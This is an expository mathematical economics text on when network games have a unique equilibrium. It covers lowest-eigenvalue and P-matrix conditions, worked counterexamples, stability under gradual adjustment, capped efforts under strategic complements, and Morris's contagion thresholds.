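Suppose best responses are linear with strength δ, and two action profiles differ by an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ. Each player's local aggregate then differs by λ times the change in that player's own action. Marginal cost differs by 1 + δλ times that change for substitutes and by 1 − δλ times that change for complements. Strong monotonicity requires this factor to be positive for every eigenvalue, so whether it holds depends on the lowest eigenvalue for substitutes and the largest for complements.

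For the complete network of four players, the eigenvalues are 3 (everyone moves together) and −1 (for example, one player does more and another does less). At δ = 0.5 the factors for substitutes are 2.5 and 0.5, both positive. For complements they are −0.5 and 1.5, so strong monotonicity fails. With substitutes, if all players raise their effort together, each faces a higher aggregate and has a stronger reason to cut back. Only movements in opposite directions can sustain themselves, and on a complete network a player who moves one way has too few neighbours moving the other way.

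Without the assumption of substitutes, the lowest-eigenvalue condition does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. Parise and Ozdaglar give the example of a complete network of N players, where each player's best response is the average of the others' actions. This is a game of complements of strength 1/(N − 1) with no standalone return. The condition holds for every N above 2, with a margin of 1 − 1/(N − 1), which is close to 1 in a large group. But the game has infinitely many equilibria, because any action level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. The spectral-norm condition fails in this example, since its margin is exactly zero.

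### Players who respond with different strengths

Melo (2018), in *A Variational Approach to Network Games*, makes a stronger claim for the lowest eigenvalue. Without specifying a payoff function, Melo states that in games of substitutes F is strongly monotone, and the equilibrium therefore unique, whenever κ1 − κ2|λ_min(G)| is positive. Melo applies this result to linear best responses 1 − θ_i × (sum of neighbours' actions), where the strength θ_i can differ between players, and takes the largest θ_i as κ2.

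Parise and Ozdaglar give a counterexample in which the lowest-eigenvalue condition holds but F, the vector of marginal costs, is not strongly monotone. Ten players are all linked to one another, nine with strength 0.1 and one with strength 0.9. The lowest eigenvalue is −1, so the condition holds with a margin of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Suppose each of the nine does 1 unit less and the tenth does 4.5 units more. Let t_i be the change in player i's action times the change in their marginal cost. Each of the nine has a marginal cost lower by 1 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 1.35, so t_i = 1.35. The tenth player's marginal cost changes by 4.5 − 0.9 × 9 = −3.6, so t_10 = 4.5 × (−3.6) = −16.2. The sum of the t_i is 9 × 1.35 − 16.2 = −4.05. Monotonicity requires this sum to be nonnegative, so F is not even monotone.

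Melo's proof wrongly treats the case in which every link has the greatest strength, 0.9, as the worst case. Strong links among the nine would limit how far they move together, but links of 0.1 hardly do.

The equilibrium in this example is still unique because F is a uniform P-function, so at least one t_i is positive for any two profiles. Parise and Ozdaglar prove that F has this property whenever the lowest-eigenvalue condition holds, each player chooses one number and all the interactions are substitutes. Their proof divides each player's marginal cost by that player's own strength, which changes no signs. The interaction term is then G itself, with the same weight for every player, so the lowest-eigenvalue condition can be applied. With linear best responses, this division amounts to using weights of the kind Rosen allowed. In the example, weights of 10 for each of the nine players and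 1/0.9 for the tenth change the sum from −4.05 to +103.5. Melo counts it as an advantage over Rosen's theorem that no such weights need to be found, but here they repair the argument. If responses are nonlinear, a player's strength varies with the aggregate and one fixed set of weights may not be enough, which is why Parise and Ozdaglar rely on the P-function property.

The conclusion of Melo's theorem can fail as well, because the theorem allows links of different strength but takes the eigenvalue from a matrix of zeros and ones. Suppose four players are arranged in a ring and all linked to each other. Neighbours on the ring discourage each other with strength 0.9, and opposite players do so with strength 0.1. Each player would choose 1 if alone. The unweighted matrix has lowest eigenvalue −1, and Melo's condition holds. Yet in one equilibrium two opposite players choose about 0.91 each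 and the other two choose 0, and in another the roles are reversed. In Parise and Ozdaglar's setting the link strengths are entries of G, whose lowest eigenvalue is then −1.7, and their condition correctly fails.

*Network Games Made Simple* (Zenou and Zhou, 2022) takes the idea behind the division further. When each action has its own interval, replacing a player's marginal cost with any expression that always has the same sign leaves the equilibria unchanged. For instance, if the best response is a strictly increasing function R of the aggregate z, then x − R(z) has the same sign as R⁻¹(x) − z, where the aggregate enters with the same weight for every player. The game on a symmetric network then has a potential even if best responses are nonlinear and differ between players. For two linked players, the condition for uniqueness is that the product of their slopes stays below 1 in absolute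 value. The equilibrium is therefore still unique when a player who responds with strength 3 faces one who responds with strength 0.2, although the conditions with κ2 = 3 all fail.

### Several activities and an open case

Players often choose more than one thing. In a model by Chen, Zenou and Zhou, which Parise and Ozdaglar extend, each person chooses an effort in two activities, such as crime and education. Neighbours' effort in the same activity has strength δ, neighbours' effort in the other activity has strength μ, and β measures how much a person's own two efforts get in each other's way, or help each other if β is negative. Here κ1 is 1 − |β| and κ2 is |δ| + |μ|, so the condition (with β the same for everyone) is

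1 − |β| − (|δ| + |μ|) w(G) > 0.

The link between a person's own activities leaves less curvature to offset network effects. In the complete network of four with β = 0.5 and μ = 0, the equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique for complements with δ below 1/6 and for substitutes with strength below 1/2. Without the link, these limits would be 1/3 and 1. When efforts are substitutes within each activity and μ is smaller than δ in absolute value, the lowest eigenvalue can serve as w(G), and F is strongly monotone. The result therefore also holds for people who divide a fixed time budget between the activities.

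This result requires all players to respond to their neighbours in the same way. Parise and Ozdaglar left open whether the lowest-eigenvalue condition implies any of the three properties when players choose several quantities and respond differently. Their 2021 survey describes the open case as games with both nonlinear best responses and several quantities per player. The two descriptions are close, because players who share a nonlinear response still react with different strengths when their aggregates differ. Zenou and Zhou's theorem covers only games in which each player chooses one quantity. *United We Fall* (2024) shows that games of substitutes played over several layers of links always have at least one equilibrium, but the open question is not about existence.

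For players with different linear responses, a small example shows that the condition alone is not enough. Fourteen people are all linked, and each chooses efforts between 0 and 1 in activities A and B, with a cost of half the square of each effort and no standalone return. Write z_A and z_B for the sums of the others' efforts. The first seven people have the best responses

A: 0.432 z_B − 0.324 z_A, B: 0.432 z_A − 0.576 z_B,

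cut off at 0 and 1, and the other seven have the same with A and B exchanged. Each person's response meets the sign requirement in Parise and Ozdaglar's theorem, κ1 is 1, κ2 is 0.9 and the lowest eigenvalue is −1, so the margin is 0.1. One equilibrium is that nobody does anything. In another, the first seven put full effort into A and the other seven put full effort into B. A member of the first group then sees z_A = 6 and z_B = 7, would like to choose 1.08 in A and −1.44 in B, and so stays at 1 and 0.

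This example depends on the limits on effort. If efforts could take any value, positive or negative, doing nothing would be the only equilibrium, because we could again divide out each player's response, this time by a matrix. With a floor and a ceiling, the marginal cost of each activity must separately have the right sign, but dividing by a matrix mixes the two marginal costs. The example does not resolve the case in which all players share one nonlinear response function.

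## Strategic substitutes: where one equilibrium becomes several

With strategic substitutes on a symmetric network, the equilibrium is unique if δ|λ_min(G)| is below 1. Bramoullé and colleagues also studied what can happen above that threshold. Each player's best response in their model is max(0, 1 − δz), where z is the sum of the neighbours' efforts and δ lies between 0 and 1. They analyse the game using a potential function, whose peaks and saddle points are the equilibria.

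### The potential

The potential is

φ(x) = (x_1 + … + x_n) − ½(x_1² + … + x_n²) − δ × (the sum of x_i x_j over all links).

If only player i's effort changes, φ has slope 1 − δz_i − x_i, which is also i's marginal payoff in the linear-quadratic game. A player who moves alone therefore changes φ and their own payoff by the same amount. In equilibrium, this slope is zero for every active player and zero or negative for every idle one. Maxima of φ over non-negative efforts meet the same conditions, as do saddle points, from which φ rises in some directions and falls in others. Minima cannot meet them, because φ always curves downwards when one player moves alone. The public good game has the same best responses, so these conditions also identify its equilibria.

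Suppose two linked players are at the symmetric equilibrium, where each chooses 1/(1 + δ). If both add t, φ changes by −(1 + δ)t². If one adds t and the other subtracts t, φ changes by (δ − 1)t². When δ is below 1, both changes are negative and the symmetric equilibrium is the peak of φ. When δ is above 1, the second change is positive, so the symmetric equilibrium is a saddle point and φ rises on either side of it towards peaks at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

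In a larger network, a move d away from an equilibrium in which everyone is active changes φ by −½(1 + δλ)‖d‖² if d is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ. These changes are all negative exactly when 1 + δλ_min > 0, which is the condition for I + δG to be positive definite. In that case φ is strictly concave, with one maximum and no saddle points. Once δ exceeds 1/|λ_min|, φ curves upwards along the eigenvector of the lowest eigenvalue, so no profile with everyone active can be a maximum. But φ always has a maximum, because raising any effort above 1 lowers it. So at least one equilibrium has an idle player. The game may or may not have other equilibria.

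### Four players in a line

For four players in a line, the lowest eigenvalue is −1.618 and the threshold is 0.618. When δ is below the threshold, each end player chooses 1/(1 + δ − δ²) and each middle player chooses (1 − δ)/(1 + δ − δ²). At δ = 0.5, these efforts are 0.8 and 0.4.

Suppose that player 2 does nothing. Player 1, with no other neighbour, chooses 1, and players 3 and 4 each choose 1/(1 + δ), as they would in an isolated pair. Doing nothing is optimal for player 2 if and only if δ(1 + 1/(1 + δ)) ≥ 1, which simplifies to δ² + δ ≥ 1. This holds for δ of about 0.618 or more, the same threshold at which φ stops being strictly concave. From that point on, the mirror-image profile with player 3 idle is also an equilibrium, as is the profile with everyone active. At δ = 0.7 the three equilibria are as follows.

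| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 2.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 2.18 |
| 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 | 1 | 2.18 |

In any equilibrium of this game, φ equals half the total effort, so the last column also ranks the equilibria by φ. The two equilibria with an idle player are local maxima of φ, and the one with everyone active is a saddle point with a slightly lower value.

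### Two-sided networks

Bramoullé and colleagues compare two networks of six players in which each player has three neighbours. One is bipartite, with three players on each side and every player linked to all three on the other side. The other is a prism, made of two triangles with each player also linked to its counterpart in the other triangle. In both networks, everyone choosing 1/(1 + 3δ) is an equilibrium at any δ. The lowest eigenvalue is −3 in the bipartite network and −2 in the prism, so the thresholds for δ are 1/3 and 1/2, respectively.

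At δ = 0.4, the prism has only the symmetric equilibrium, with an effort of 0.45 each. The bipartite network also has two others, in which one side chooses 1 and the other chooses 0. This is because the two networks respond differently to a small change. If one player in the bipartite network does a little more, three players on the other side cut back, and each makes the full adjustment because none of them are linked to each other. In the prism, two of the three neighbours are linked, so when one cuts back, the other has less reason to, and the disturbance shrinks.

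The prism also has several equilibria when δ is above 1/2. At δ = 0.55, one player in each triangle can be idle if the two are not linked. The remaining four form a line, with efforts of 0.80 at the ends and 0.36 in the middle. There are six ways to choose the idle players, and so six equilibria of this kind.

|λ_min| tends to be large when the players divide into two groups with many links between the groups and few within them. Bramoullé and colleagues prove that, for any division into two groups, |λ_min| is at least 2(b − w)/n, where b is the number of links between the groups and w the number within them. For the bipartite network this bound is 3. Adding links can therefore move the threshold either way. With 19 players on a circle, each linked to the k nearest, |λ_min| is about 2 for k = 2, peaks at about 4 for k = 14, and is 1 when everyone is linked to everyone.

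Their application to research spending shows how this affects which firms do research. Eight firms, four in each of two towns, learn from the firms they are linked to. The firms in each town form a ring, and four extra links give every firm three neighbours. In the first network, each firm has one link to the other town, and the lowest eigenvalue is −3. In the second, two firms in each town have a link to the other town and the remaining two are linked to each other, which gives a lowest eigenvalue of about −2.24. At δ = 0.4, all eight firms do research in the second network. In the first, the only outcomes that survive small disturbances are those in which four firms do all the research and the other four benefit from it.

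### Which equilibria are stable

Having several equilibria matters less if players would leave most of them after a small disturbance. Bramoullé and colleagues test this by letting players adjust gradually. As they adjust, φ rises until they reach an equilibrium. An equilibrium is therefore stable, meaning that players return to it after any small enough disturbance, exactly when it is a strict local maximum of φ.

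This leads to a test on part of the network. Let A be the set of active players and G_A the network of links among them. If every idle player would stay idle after a small change in the neighbours' efforts, the equilibrium is stable exactly when

δ|λ_min(G_A)| < 1.

In the line at δ = 0.7, the equilibrium with everyone active fails, since 0.7 × 1.618 is 1.13, which is above 1. The other two pass because their active players are one isolated player and one linked pair, so the lowest eigenvalue is −1 and 0.7 × 1 is below 1. The prism's six equilibria with two idle players also pass, because 0.55 × 1.618 is 0.89.

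Above the threshold for the whole network, every stable equilibrium therefore has at least one idle player. When players are identical, economists often look only for the symmetric equilibrium, which is a mistake here because that equilibrium is unstable. The six players in the bipartite network have the same payoffs and equivalent positions, yet above δ = 1/3 they end up divided into contributors and free riders. Bramoullé and colleagues also prove that a stable equilibrium has a minimal set of active players, meaning that no other equilibrium has only some of those players active.

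They apply the test to a stylised model of crime in which, as in Ballester and colleagues' game, each person's crime discourages everyone else's, but has a weaker effect on friends. With two groups of three friends and a cost parameter of 0.75, the lowest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects is −0.95, and all six people commit the same amount of crime, 0.041. If harsher punishment raises the cost to 0.875, friendship matters more and the eigenvalue falls to −1.025, which makes equal crime by all six unstable. In the stable equilibria, one group commits no crime and each member of the other commits 0.042, slightly more than before the punishment rose, although total crime falls by about half.

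Even when there are several equilibria, adding a link or raising δ cannot increase the largest total effort that any equilibrium produces. Either change lowers φ or leaves it unchanged at every profile, so the maximum of φ cannot rise, and in equilibrium φ is half the total effort. Individual efforts may go up or down, and so may the smallest equilibrium total.

### Perfect substitutes and the number of equilibria

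At δ = 1 a neighbour's effort is as good as one's own. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) showed in *Public goods in networks* that every network then has an equilibrium in which some players contribute and others free ride. These equilibria correspond to maximal independent sets, which are groups of players in which no two are linked and everyone outside the group has a neighbour in it. If the members choose 1 and everyone else chooses 0, nobody wants to change, because a member receives nothing from others and an outsider already receives at least one unit.

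Even sparse networks can have very many of these sets. Take a central player linked to one member of each of k separate pairs. If the centre contributes, the member of each pair not linked to it must contribute, which gives one set. If the centre does not contribute, exactly one member of each pair does, and at least one of these contributors must be linked to the centre, which gives 2^k − 1 sets. With k = 20, the network has 41 players, 40 links and 1,048,576 equilibria in which every player contributes fully or not at all.

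Bramoullé and colleagues list the equilibria for other values of δ by going through the possible sets of active players. For each set, they solve the linear best-response equations of its members, then check that no effort is negative and that everyone outside the set receives enough to stay idle. For almost every δ, each set yields at most one equilibrium, so the number of equilibria is finite. But n players have 2^n subsets, about a million for 20 players and 10^15 for 50. A better method may skip many of these subsets, but when there are exponentially many equilibria, any method needs exponential time to list them all.

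An equilibrium with the largest total effort can be hard to find. At δ = 1, that total equals the size of the network's largest independent set. Finding such a set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly on every large network.

At δ = 1, equilibria also often form continuous ranges rather than isolated points. Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, checked the 11.7 million different connected networks of ten players and found such a range in at least 99.5 per cent of them. No single point in a range can be stable, because a small move along the range leads to another equilibrium. Bervoets and Faure therefore ask whether players return to the range as a whole. A range is stable exactly when, for every contributor in each of its all-or-nothing equilibria, the neighbours who depend on that contributor alone are all linked to one another.

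If two players who depend on the same single contributor were not linked, both could contribute in that player's place. Total effort would be higher, so φ would be higher too, and even small steps in that direction raise it. In the four-player star, for example, the equilibrium in which only the centre contributes is unstable, because all three outer players depend on the centre and none is linked to another. The other all-or-nothing equilibrium, in which only the outer players contribute, is stable because nobody depends on a single contributor.

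The stable equilibrium here is the costlier one. When the centre contributes, everybody has one unit of the good at a total cost of one. When the outer players contribute, the total cost is three, and the only gain is that the centre has three units instead of one. Those two extra units are worth less to the centre than they cost, because the benefit is concave and marginal benefit already equals marginal cost at one unit. Bramoullé and Kranton make the wider point that free riding can benefit society when the contributors are collectively linked to many people.

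Requiring stability often leaves one candidate, but less often in larger networks. Bervoets and Faure found a single stable range or point in 83 per cent of connected networks of four players and in 68 per cent of those of ten. Nineteen of the ten-player networks have six stable ranges or points. For δ below 1, Bramoullé and Kranton reported in their 2015 survey that most equilibria were unstable in exploratory simulations, but how this share depends on the network was still unknown.

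### When the threshold is exact

If every player has k neighbours, everyone choosing 1/(1 + kδ) is an equilibrium at every δ. When δ exceeds 1/|λ_min|, there is also an equilibrium with an idle player, so the threshold is exact on these networks. It is also exact on the line, where players have different numbers of neighbours, because the equilibrium with everyone active still exists for every δ below 1.

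In the four-player star, by contrast, the equilibrium is unique for every δ below 1, even though the lowest eigenvalue is −√3 and the threshold is therefore 0.577. For δ below 1/3, all four players are active. From 1/3 on, the three outer players choose 1, which provides enough for the centre to choose 0. The equilibrium with everyone active therefore disappears well before δ reaches 0.577, so it cannot coexist with another equilibrium there.

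This is consistent with a theorem of Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Provision of Public Goods on Networks*, although the two seem to conflict. They allow each player a different standalone return θ_i, so that the best response is max(0, θ_i − δz_i). Their theorem is that a linear game has a unique equilibrium if and only if I + δG is a P-matrix (all its same-row, same-column blocks have positive determinants). A symmetric matrix is a P-matrix exactly when it is positive definite, so for the star the theorem gives the threshold 0.577 again. But the theorem concerns uniqueness for every choice of θ_i. If I + δG is not a P-matrix, the game has several equilibria or none for at least one choice of θ_i, not necessarily for all of them. *United We Fall* restates the theorem and gives this reading in a footnote.

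The star at δ = 0.7 shows the difference. With θ = 1 for everyone, the centre does nothing in the only equilibrium. Now raise the centre's θ from 1 to 1.8 and leave the others at 1. The game has three equilibria:

| Centre | Each outer player | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0.64 | 0.55 | no |

In the first equilibrium, the outer players receive 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26, more than the 1 they want. In the second, the centre receives 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, more than the 1.8 it wants. For any δ, the same reasoning gives three equilibria whenever the centre's θ lies between 1/δ and 3δ. This window opens exactly at the threshold, δ = 1/√3, where it contains only θ = √3. It widens as δ rises but does not reach θ = 1 until δ = 1, so with equal returns the multiplicity does not appear for any δ between 0.577 and 1.

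The relevant threshold depends on what is known about the players' standalone returns. If the returns are known to be equal, the star has a unique equilibrium up to δ = 1. If they are unknown, or if a policy may change them, only the P-matrix condition rules out a second equilibrium. Allouch (2015), in *On the private provision of public goods on networks*, proves existence and uniqueness for best responses that need not be linear. *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (2025), which studies networks with one-way links, describes both the lowest-eigenvalue condition and Allouch's conditions for nonlinear best responses as sufficient for uniqueness.

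The proof of the theorem also shows how to construct returns with more than one equilibrium. Let M = I + δG. If M is not a P-matrix, there is a nonzero vector d for which no entry of Md has the same sign as the matching entry of d. Let x be d with its negative entries replaced by zeros, and let y be −d with its negative entries replaced by zeros. If each θ_i is the smaller of (Mx)_i and (My)_i, then x and y are both equilibria. At x, every marginal cost (Mx)_i − θ_i is at least zero, and it is zero for the active players; the same holds at y with My in place of Mx. For the star at δ = 0.7, we can take d to be the eigenvector of the lowest eigenvalue, (√3, −1, −1, −1). This gives the others a return of 1 and the centre a return of 1.73, inside the window that contains 1.8.

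The other direction follows from the argument about the products t_i. If x and y are both equilibria and d = x − y, then d_i(Md)_i ≤ 0 for every i. If M is a P-matrix, this implies d = 0, so x = y.

### Links that run one way

The P-matrix theorem makes the lowest-eigenvalue condition exact on symmetric networks, and it also covers networks with one-way or unequal links. For two players whose efforts reduce each other's best responses at rates g_12 and g_21, I + G is a P-matrix exactly when g_12 g_21 is below 1, which matches Zenou and Zhou's condition on the product of the slopes.

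Combining two networks that meet this condition can produce one that does not. In an example from *United We Fall*, player 1 responds to player 2 at rate 4 on the first network, and player 2 responds to player 1 at rate 1/5. On the second network, player 1 ignores player 2, who responds at rate 1. The products of the two rates are 0.8 and 0, so each network alone guarantees a unique equilibrium. If both players give the two networks equal weight, the rates average to 2 and 0.6, and their product is 1.2. With standalone returns of 1 for player 1 and 0.5 for player 2, there are then two equilibria, (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). This cannot happen with symmetric networks, because a weighted average of positive definite matrices is positive definite.

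The gap between the conditions is wider in a one-way ring. Suppose player 1 responds to player 2, player 2 to player 3, and player 3 to player 1, each at rate δ. The determinant of I + δG is 1 + δ³ and the smaller blocks all have determinant 1, so the equilibrium is unique however large δ is. The contraction condition guarantees this only for δ below 1. Bramoullé and colleagues use Rosen's theorem to extend their condition to one-way links by averaging the influence in the two directions, which guarantees uniqueness in this ring for δ below 2. With four players in the ring, the determinant is 1 − δ⁴, and above δ = 1 there are again several equilibria. In two of them, every second player chooses 1 and the others choose 0, a pattern that is impossible in a ring of odd length.

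On a symmetric network, a unique equilibrium is always stable under gradual adjustment, but in the ring of three it may not be. At δ = 3 the ring's only equilibrium is an effort of 1/4 by each player. If the players adjust gradually from slightly unequal efforts, the differences grow and the efforts keep cycling without settling. *United We Fall* proves that a unique equilibrium is "strongly stable", meaning that a small change in the payoffs or the links moves the equilibrium only a little. The ring's equilibrium has that property at every δ, even where gradual adjustment leads away from it.

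Checking the exact condition can also require a lot of computation. On a symmetric network, a computer needs to find only one eigenvalue, which is quick even with thousands of players. Without symmetry, the matrix must be a P-matrix, which by definition means that each of 2^n − 1 blocks has a positive determinant, and *United We Fall* notes that verifying uniqueness is NP-hard in general. For a large network with one-way links, a researcher may therefore have to use the stricter conditions based on row sums or the spectral norm.

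## Strategic complements: no equilibrium, one, or several

In a game of substitutes, no player wants to do more than they would do alone. Efforts therefore stay bounded, and Bramoullé and Kranton point out that this guarantees an equilibrium. Complements do not bound efforts in this way. When the contraction condition fails, a game of complements may have no equilibrium, exactly one, or several, depending partly on whether actions have an upper limit and on what players would choose if their neighbours did nothing.

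### Effort without a limit

The three-player line, with a standalone return of 1 for each player, has one equilibrium when δ is below 0.707. At δ = 0.8 there is none. Every best response is at least 1, so nobody is idle, and an equilibrium would have to solve

end player = 1 + 0.8 × middle, middle = 1 + 1.6 × end player.

The only solution is about −6.43 for each end player and −9.29 for the middle one, but efforts cannot be negative, so there is no equilibrium. If all three start at zero and repeatedly respond at the same time, their efforts rise to (1, 1, 1), (1.8, 2.6, 1.8), (3.1, 3.9, 3.1), (4.1, 5.9, 4.1) and keep growing without limit.

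The same happens on any connected symmetric network without negative links when δλ_max is 1 or more and every standalone return is positive. The largest eigenvalue of such a network has an eigenvector with only positive entries. Use these entries as weights, and let S be the weighted total of the players' efforts and T the weighted total of their standalone returns. The weighted total of the local aggregates is λ_max S, so an equilibrium requires

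S = δλ_max S + T.

Since T is positive, the right-hand side exceeds S whenever δλ_max ≥ 1. Positive returns are necessary for this argument, because if every θ is zero or negative, everyone doing nothing is an equilibrium at any δ.

### A cap on effort

Real actions usually have a limit. For example, a student can study for at most 24 hours a day. Suppose nobody on the line can exceed 10, so that the best response is min(10, 1 + 0.8z). Then (9, 10, 9) is the only equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because the end players want 1 + 8 = 9, and the middle player wants 1 + 0.8 × 18 = 15.4 but can choose only 10. There is no other because if the middle player chose less than 10, the end players would choose less than 9. Nobody would then be at the cap, so the uncapped equations would apply again, and their solution is negative.

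In general, uniqueness follows from the shape of the best response. Let f map each profile of actions to the best responses, and suppose that f is increasing, concave and positive at zero. If x and y are both equilibria, all their entries are positive. Let t be the largest number up to 1 for which ty ≤ x in every entry. If t < 1, some player has the same action in ty as in x. But concavity and f(0) > 0 give f(ty) > tf(y) = ty for every player, and x = f(x) ≥ f(ty) because f is increasing. So x > ty for every player, a contradiction. Hence t = 1 and y ≤ x. The same argument with x and y exchanged gives x ≤ y, so x = y.

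Kennan (2001), in *Uniqueness of Positive Fixed Points for Increasing Concave Functions on Rn*, proved a version for strictly concave maps f that are zero at zero, like the square root. Zero is then a fixed point, and there is exactly one positive fixed point if f lies above its argument at some point and below it at another. Ceparano and Quartieri (2015), in *Nash equilibrium uniqueness in nice games with isotone best replies*, weakened the concavity requirement. Their condition compares two profiles only when no player does less in the second than in the first.

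The response min(10, 1 + 0.8z) is concave because it is the smaller of two linear functions. The equilibrium is unique for any cap, any δ and any network without negative links, as long as the standalone returns are positive. Belhaj, Bramoullé and Deroïan (2012), in *Network Games under Strategic Complementarities*, proved this for linear best responses. The journal version, *Network games under strategic complementarities* (2014), covers all concave best responses and some that are not concave. The proof above also works for some responses that are not concave, because it needs only f(ty) > tf(y). This means that when all the neighbours cut their effort by some percentage, a player's best response falls by a smaller percentage. For two linked players with a cap of 2, the response min(2, 1 + 0.3z²) meets this condition although it curves upwards and its slope exceeds 1 just before the cap.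 The only equilibrium is for both to choose 2.

When uniqueness depends on a cap on effort, the cap largely determines the predicted equilibrium. Raising the cap from 10 to 20 changes the equilibrium on the line to (17, 20, 17), whereas at δ = 0.5 the equilibrium is (3, 4, 3) for every cap of 4 or more. Researchers therefore need to know the limit on effort when δ is above the threshold, but it matters little below it.

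Players below the cap treat the effort of capped neighbours as a fixed addition to their own standalone return, and play the linear game among themselves. By the weighted-total argument, the network that connects them must satisfy δλ_max < 1. On the line, this network is just the two end players, who are not linked to each other. Passacantando and Raciti (2021), in *A note on Network Games with strategic complements and the Katz-Bonacich centrality*, derive a formula for such equilibria in terms of centrality. They also prove that no player exerts more effort in equilibrium than in the social optimum.

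Caps weaken two features of the uncapped game that Belhaj and colleagues examine, including the link between centrality and effort. For example, a network might consist of a star with nine outer players and a separate ring of three, with δ = 0.3 and θ = 1. Without a cap, each outer player of the star chooses 6.84 and each ring player 2.5. A cap of 4 lowers the centre's effort from 19.5 to 4, so the outer players drop to 2.2, below the 2.5 that ring players still choose.

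The cap also limits how far shocks spread. At δ = 0.5 without a cap, raising one end player's θ by 0.5 on the line raises the other end player's effort by 0.25. In the capped equilibrium (9, 10, 9), the same change raises that player's own effort to 9.5 and affects nobody else, because the middle player is already at the cap. Bramoullé and Kranton show that a small positive shock reaches another player only along a path of players who are below the cap. As standalone returns rise, more players reach the cap and fewer such paths remain.

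### Changing only the intercept

Two linked players each choose an effort between 0 and 3, and each has the best response min(3, 1 + 2y), where y is the other's effort. Each chooses at least 1, so each best response is 3, and (3, 3) is the only equilibrium. If the best response is instead min(3, max(0, 2y − 1)), the slope, the cap and the network are the same, but there are three equilibria: (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 3). The contraction factor is 2 in both games, so its value does not show which game has a unique equilibrium.

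With a negative intercept, a player does nothing until the neighbour's effort passes a minimum, here one half. The best response is flat at first and then rises, so it is not concave. The second game fails only one of Ceparano and Quartieri's conditions for smooth payoffs, that a player's marginal payoff be positive when all efforts are zero. Bramoullé and Kranton's survey reports uniqueness for "any game with pure complements", which is too broad without that condition. For a general intercept θ, with the best response min(3, max(0, θ + 2y)), the equilibria are as follows.

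| Intercept θ | Effort of both players in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below −3 | 0 |
| Between −3 and 0 | 0, −θ or 3 |
| Above 0 | 3 |

At θ = −3 and θ = 0, the middle equilibrium merges with one of the others. The two players exert equal effort in every equilibrium. If one exerted less, that player would be responding to the larger effort and, because the response is increasing, would choose at least as much effort as the other, which is a contradiction.

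### Ordered equilibria

The equilibria of this game can be ranked from 0, the smallest, to 3, the largest. Every game of complements with bounded actions has a smallest and a largest equilibrium, and each player's action in any other equilibrium lies between that player's actions in these two.

To see why, start with everyone at the lowest action and let all players respond repeatedly. The first responses cannot be below the starting point, and since best responses are increasing, each later round is at least as high as the one before. The actions rise towards a limit, which is an equilibrium if best responses are continuous. Any equilibrium x is at least as high as the starting point, so the responses to x, which are x itself, are at least as high as the first responses. Repeating this step shows that x is at least as high as the limit, so the limit is the smallest equilibrium. Starting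 from the highest actions leads to the largest equilibrium in the same way.

Alfred Tarski's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion without continuity. Economists took up this approach around 1990 through the work of Xavier Vives and of Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. It requires increasing differences, meaning that a player's gain from moving to a higher action does not shrink when the others do more. Parise and Ozdaglar note that payoffs need not be quasi-concave, so a best response may jump from one action to a distant one. The 2024 survey *Strategic complementarity in games* lists not needing quasi-concavity or smoothness among the approach's main strengths.

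The ordering gives a test for uniqueness that takes little computation. If the runs of responses from the lowest and highest profiles reach the same profile, there is only one equilibrium. On the capped line, the top run reaches (9, 10, 9) after one round and the bottom run after seven. In a network of ten separate pairs with θ = −1, two runs also find the smallest and largest equilibria, although the network has tens of thousands of equilibria in total.

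These runs also show what players can work out by reasoning alone. On the capped line, choosing less than 1 is never optimal. Players who know this about each other will not choose less than the second round's actions, and so on, until only (9, 10, 9) is left. Ceparano and Quartieri cite results by Milgrom and Roberts that eliminating bad choices in this way leaves a single profile exactly when the equilibrium is unique. In that case, a wide range of learning processes also leads to the equilibrium.

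When there are several equilibria, one can still predict the direction in which the smallest and largest move. Raising any player's θ, adding a link or raising δ never lowers any player's best response, so no player's effort falls in either of these equilibria. With substitutes, the same changes can raise or lower a player's effort.

Starting from any equilibrium, an increase in returns raises effort or leaves it unchanged, even though the middle equilibrium can fall. If θ rises from −1 to −0.5 for both players in the pair, the middle equilibrium falls from 1 to 0.5, but two players who were choosing 1 would respond with 1.5, then 2.5, then 3.

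The size of the effect depends on history. Suppose the pair is at 0 with θ = −1. A subsidy that raises θ to −0.1 changes nothing, while one that raises it to 0.1 moves both players to 3. If the subsidy then ends and θ returns to −1, they stay at 3. With linear-quadratic payoffs, each player earns 10.5 at (3, 3) and nothing at (0, 0), so both prefer (3, 3). The bounds from the ordering, 0 and 3, do not help predict which outcome will occur, since they span every possible action.

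### Two actions

The best response must jump when players have only two actions, such as adopting a technology or not. In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) studied this case on infinite networks in which each player has a limited number of neighbours. Each player chooses 0 or 1 and uses that action with every neighbour. Matching a neighbour on 1 gives a payoff of 1 − q, matching on 0 gives q, and failing to match gives zero. Action 1 is therefore a best response when at least a share q of the neighbours choose it. One neighbour's switch can change a player's best response from 0 to 1, so no contraction condition can hold.

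Everyone choosing 0 and everyone choosing 1 are both equilibria. Whether the two actions can coexist in equilibrium depends on how closed the groups in the network are. Morris calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of their neighbours inside it. A group can choose 1 while everyone else chooses 0 if the group is q-cohesive and the rest are (1 − q)-cohesive. In a network of two triangles joined by a single link, the two players on that link each have two of their three neighbours in their own triangle, so each triangle is 2/3-cohesive. One triangle can therefore choose 1 and the other 0 for any q between 1/3 and 2/3.

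Morris also studies a network's contagion threshold, the largest q for which action 1 can spread by best responses from a finite group to the whole population. The threshold is 1/2 when players stand in a line. On a square grid, it is 1/4 if each player has four neighbours and 3/8 if diagonal neighbours also count. On a tree where each player has m subordinates, it is 1/(m + 1).

No network has a threshold above 1/2. If one did, each new adopter, beyond some point, would have more neighbours among existing adopters than among non-adopters, so each adoption would reduce the number of links between the two groups. That number starts out finite and cannot fall forever, so the spread would have to stop.

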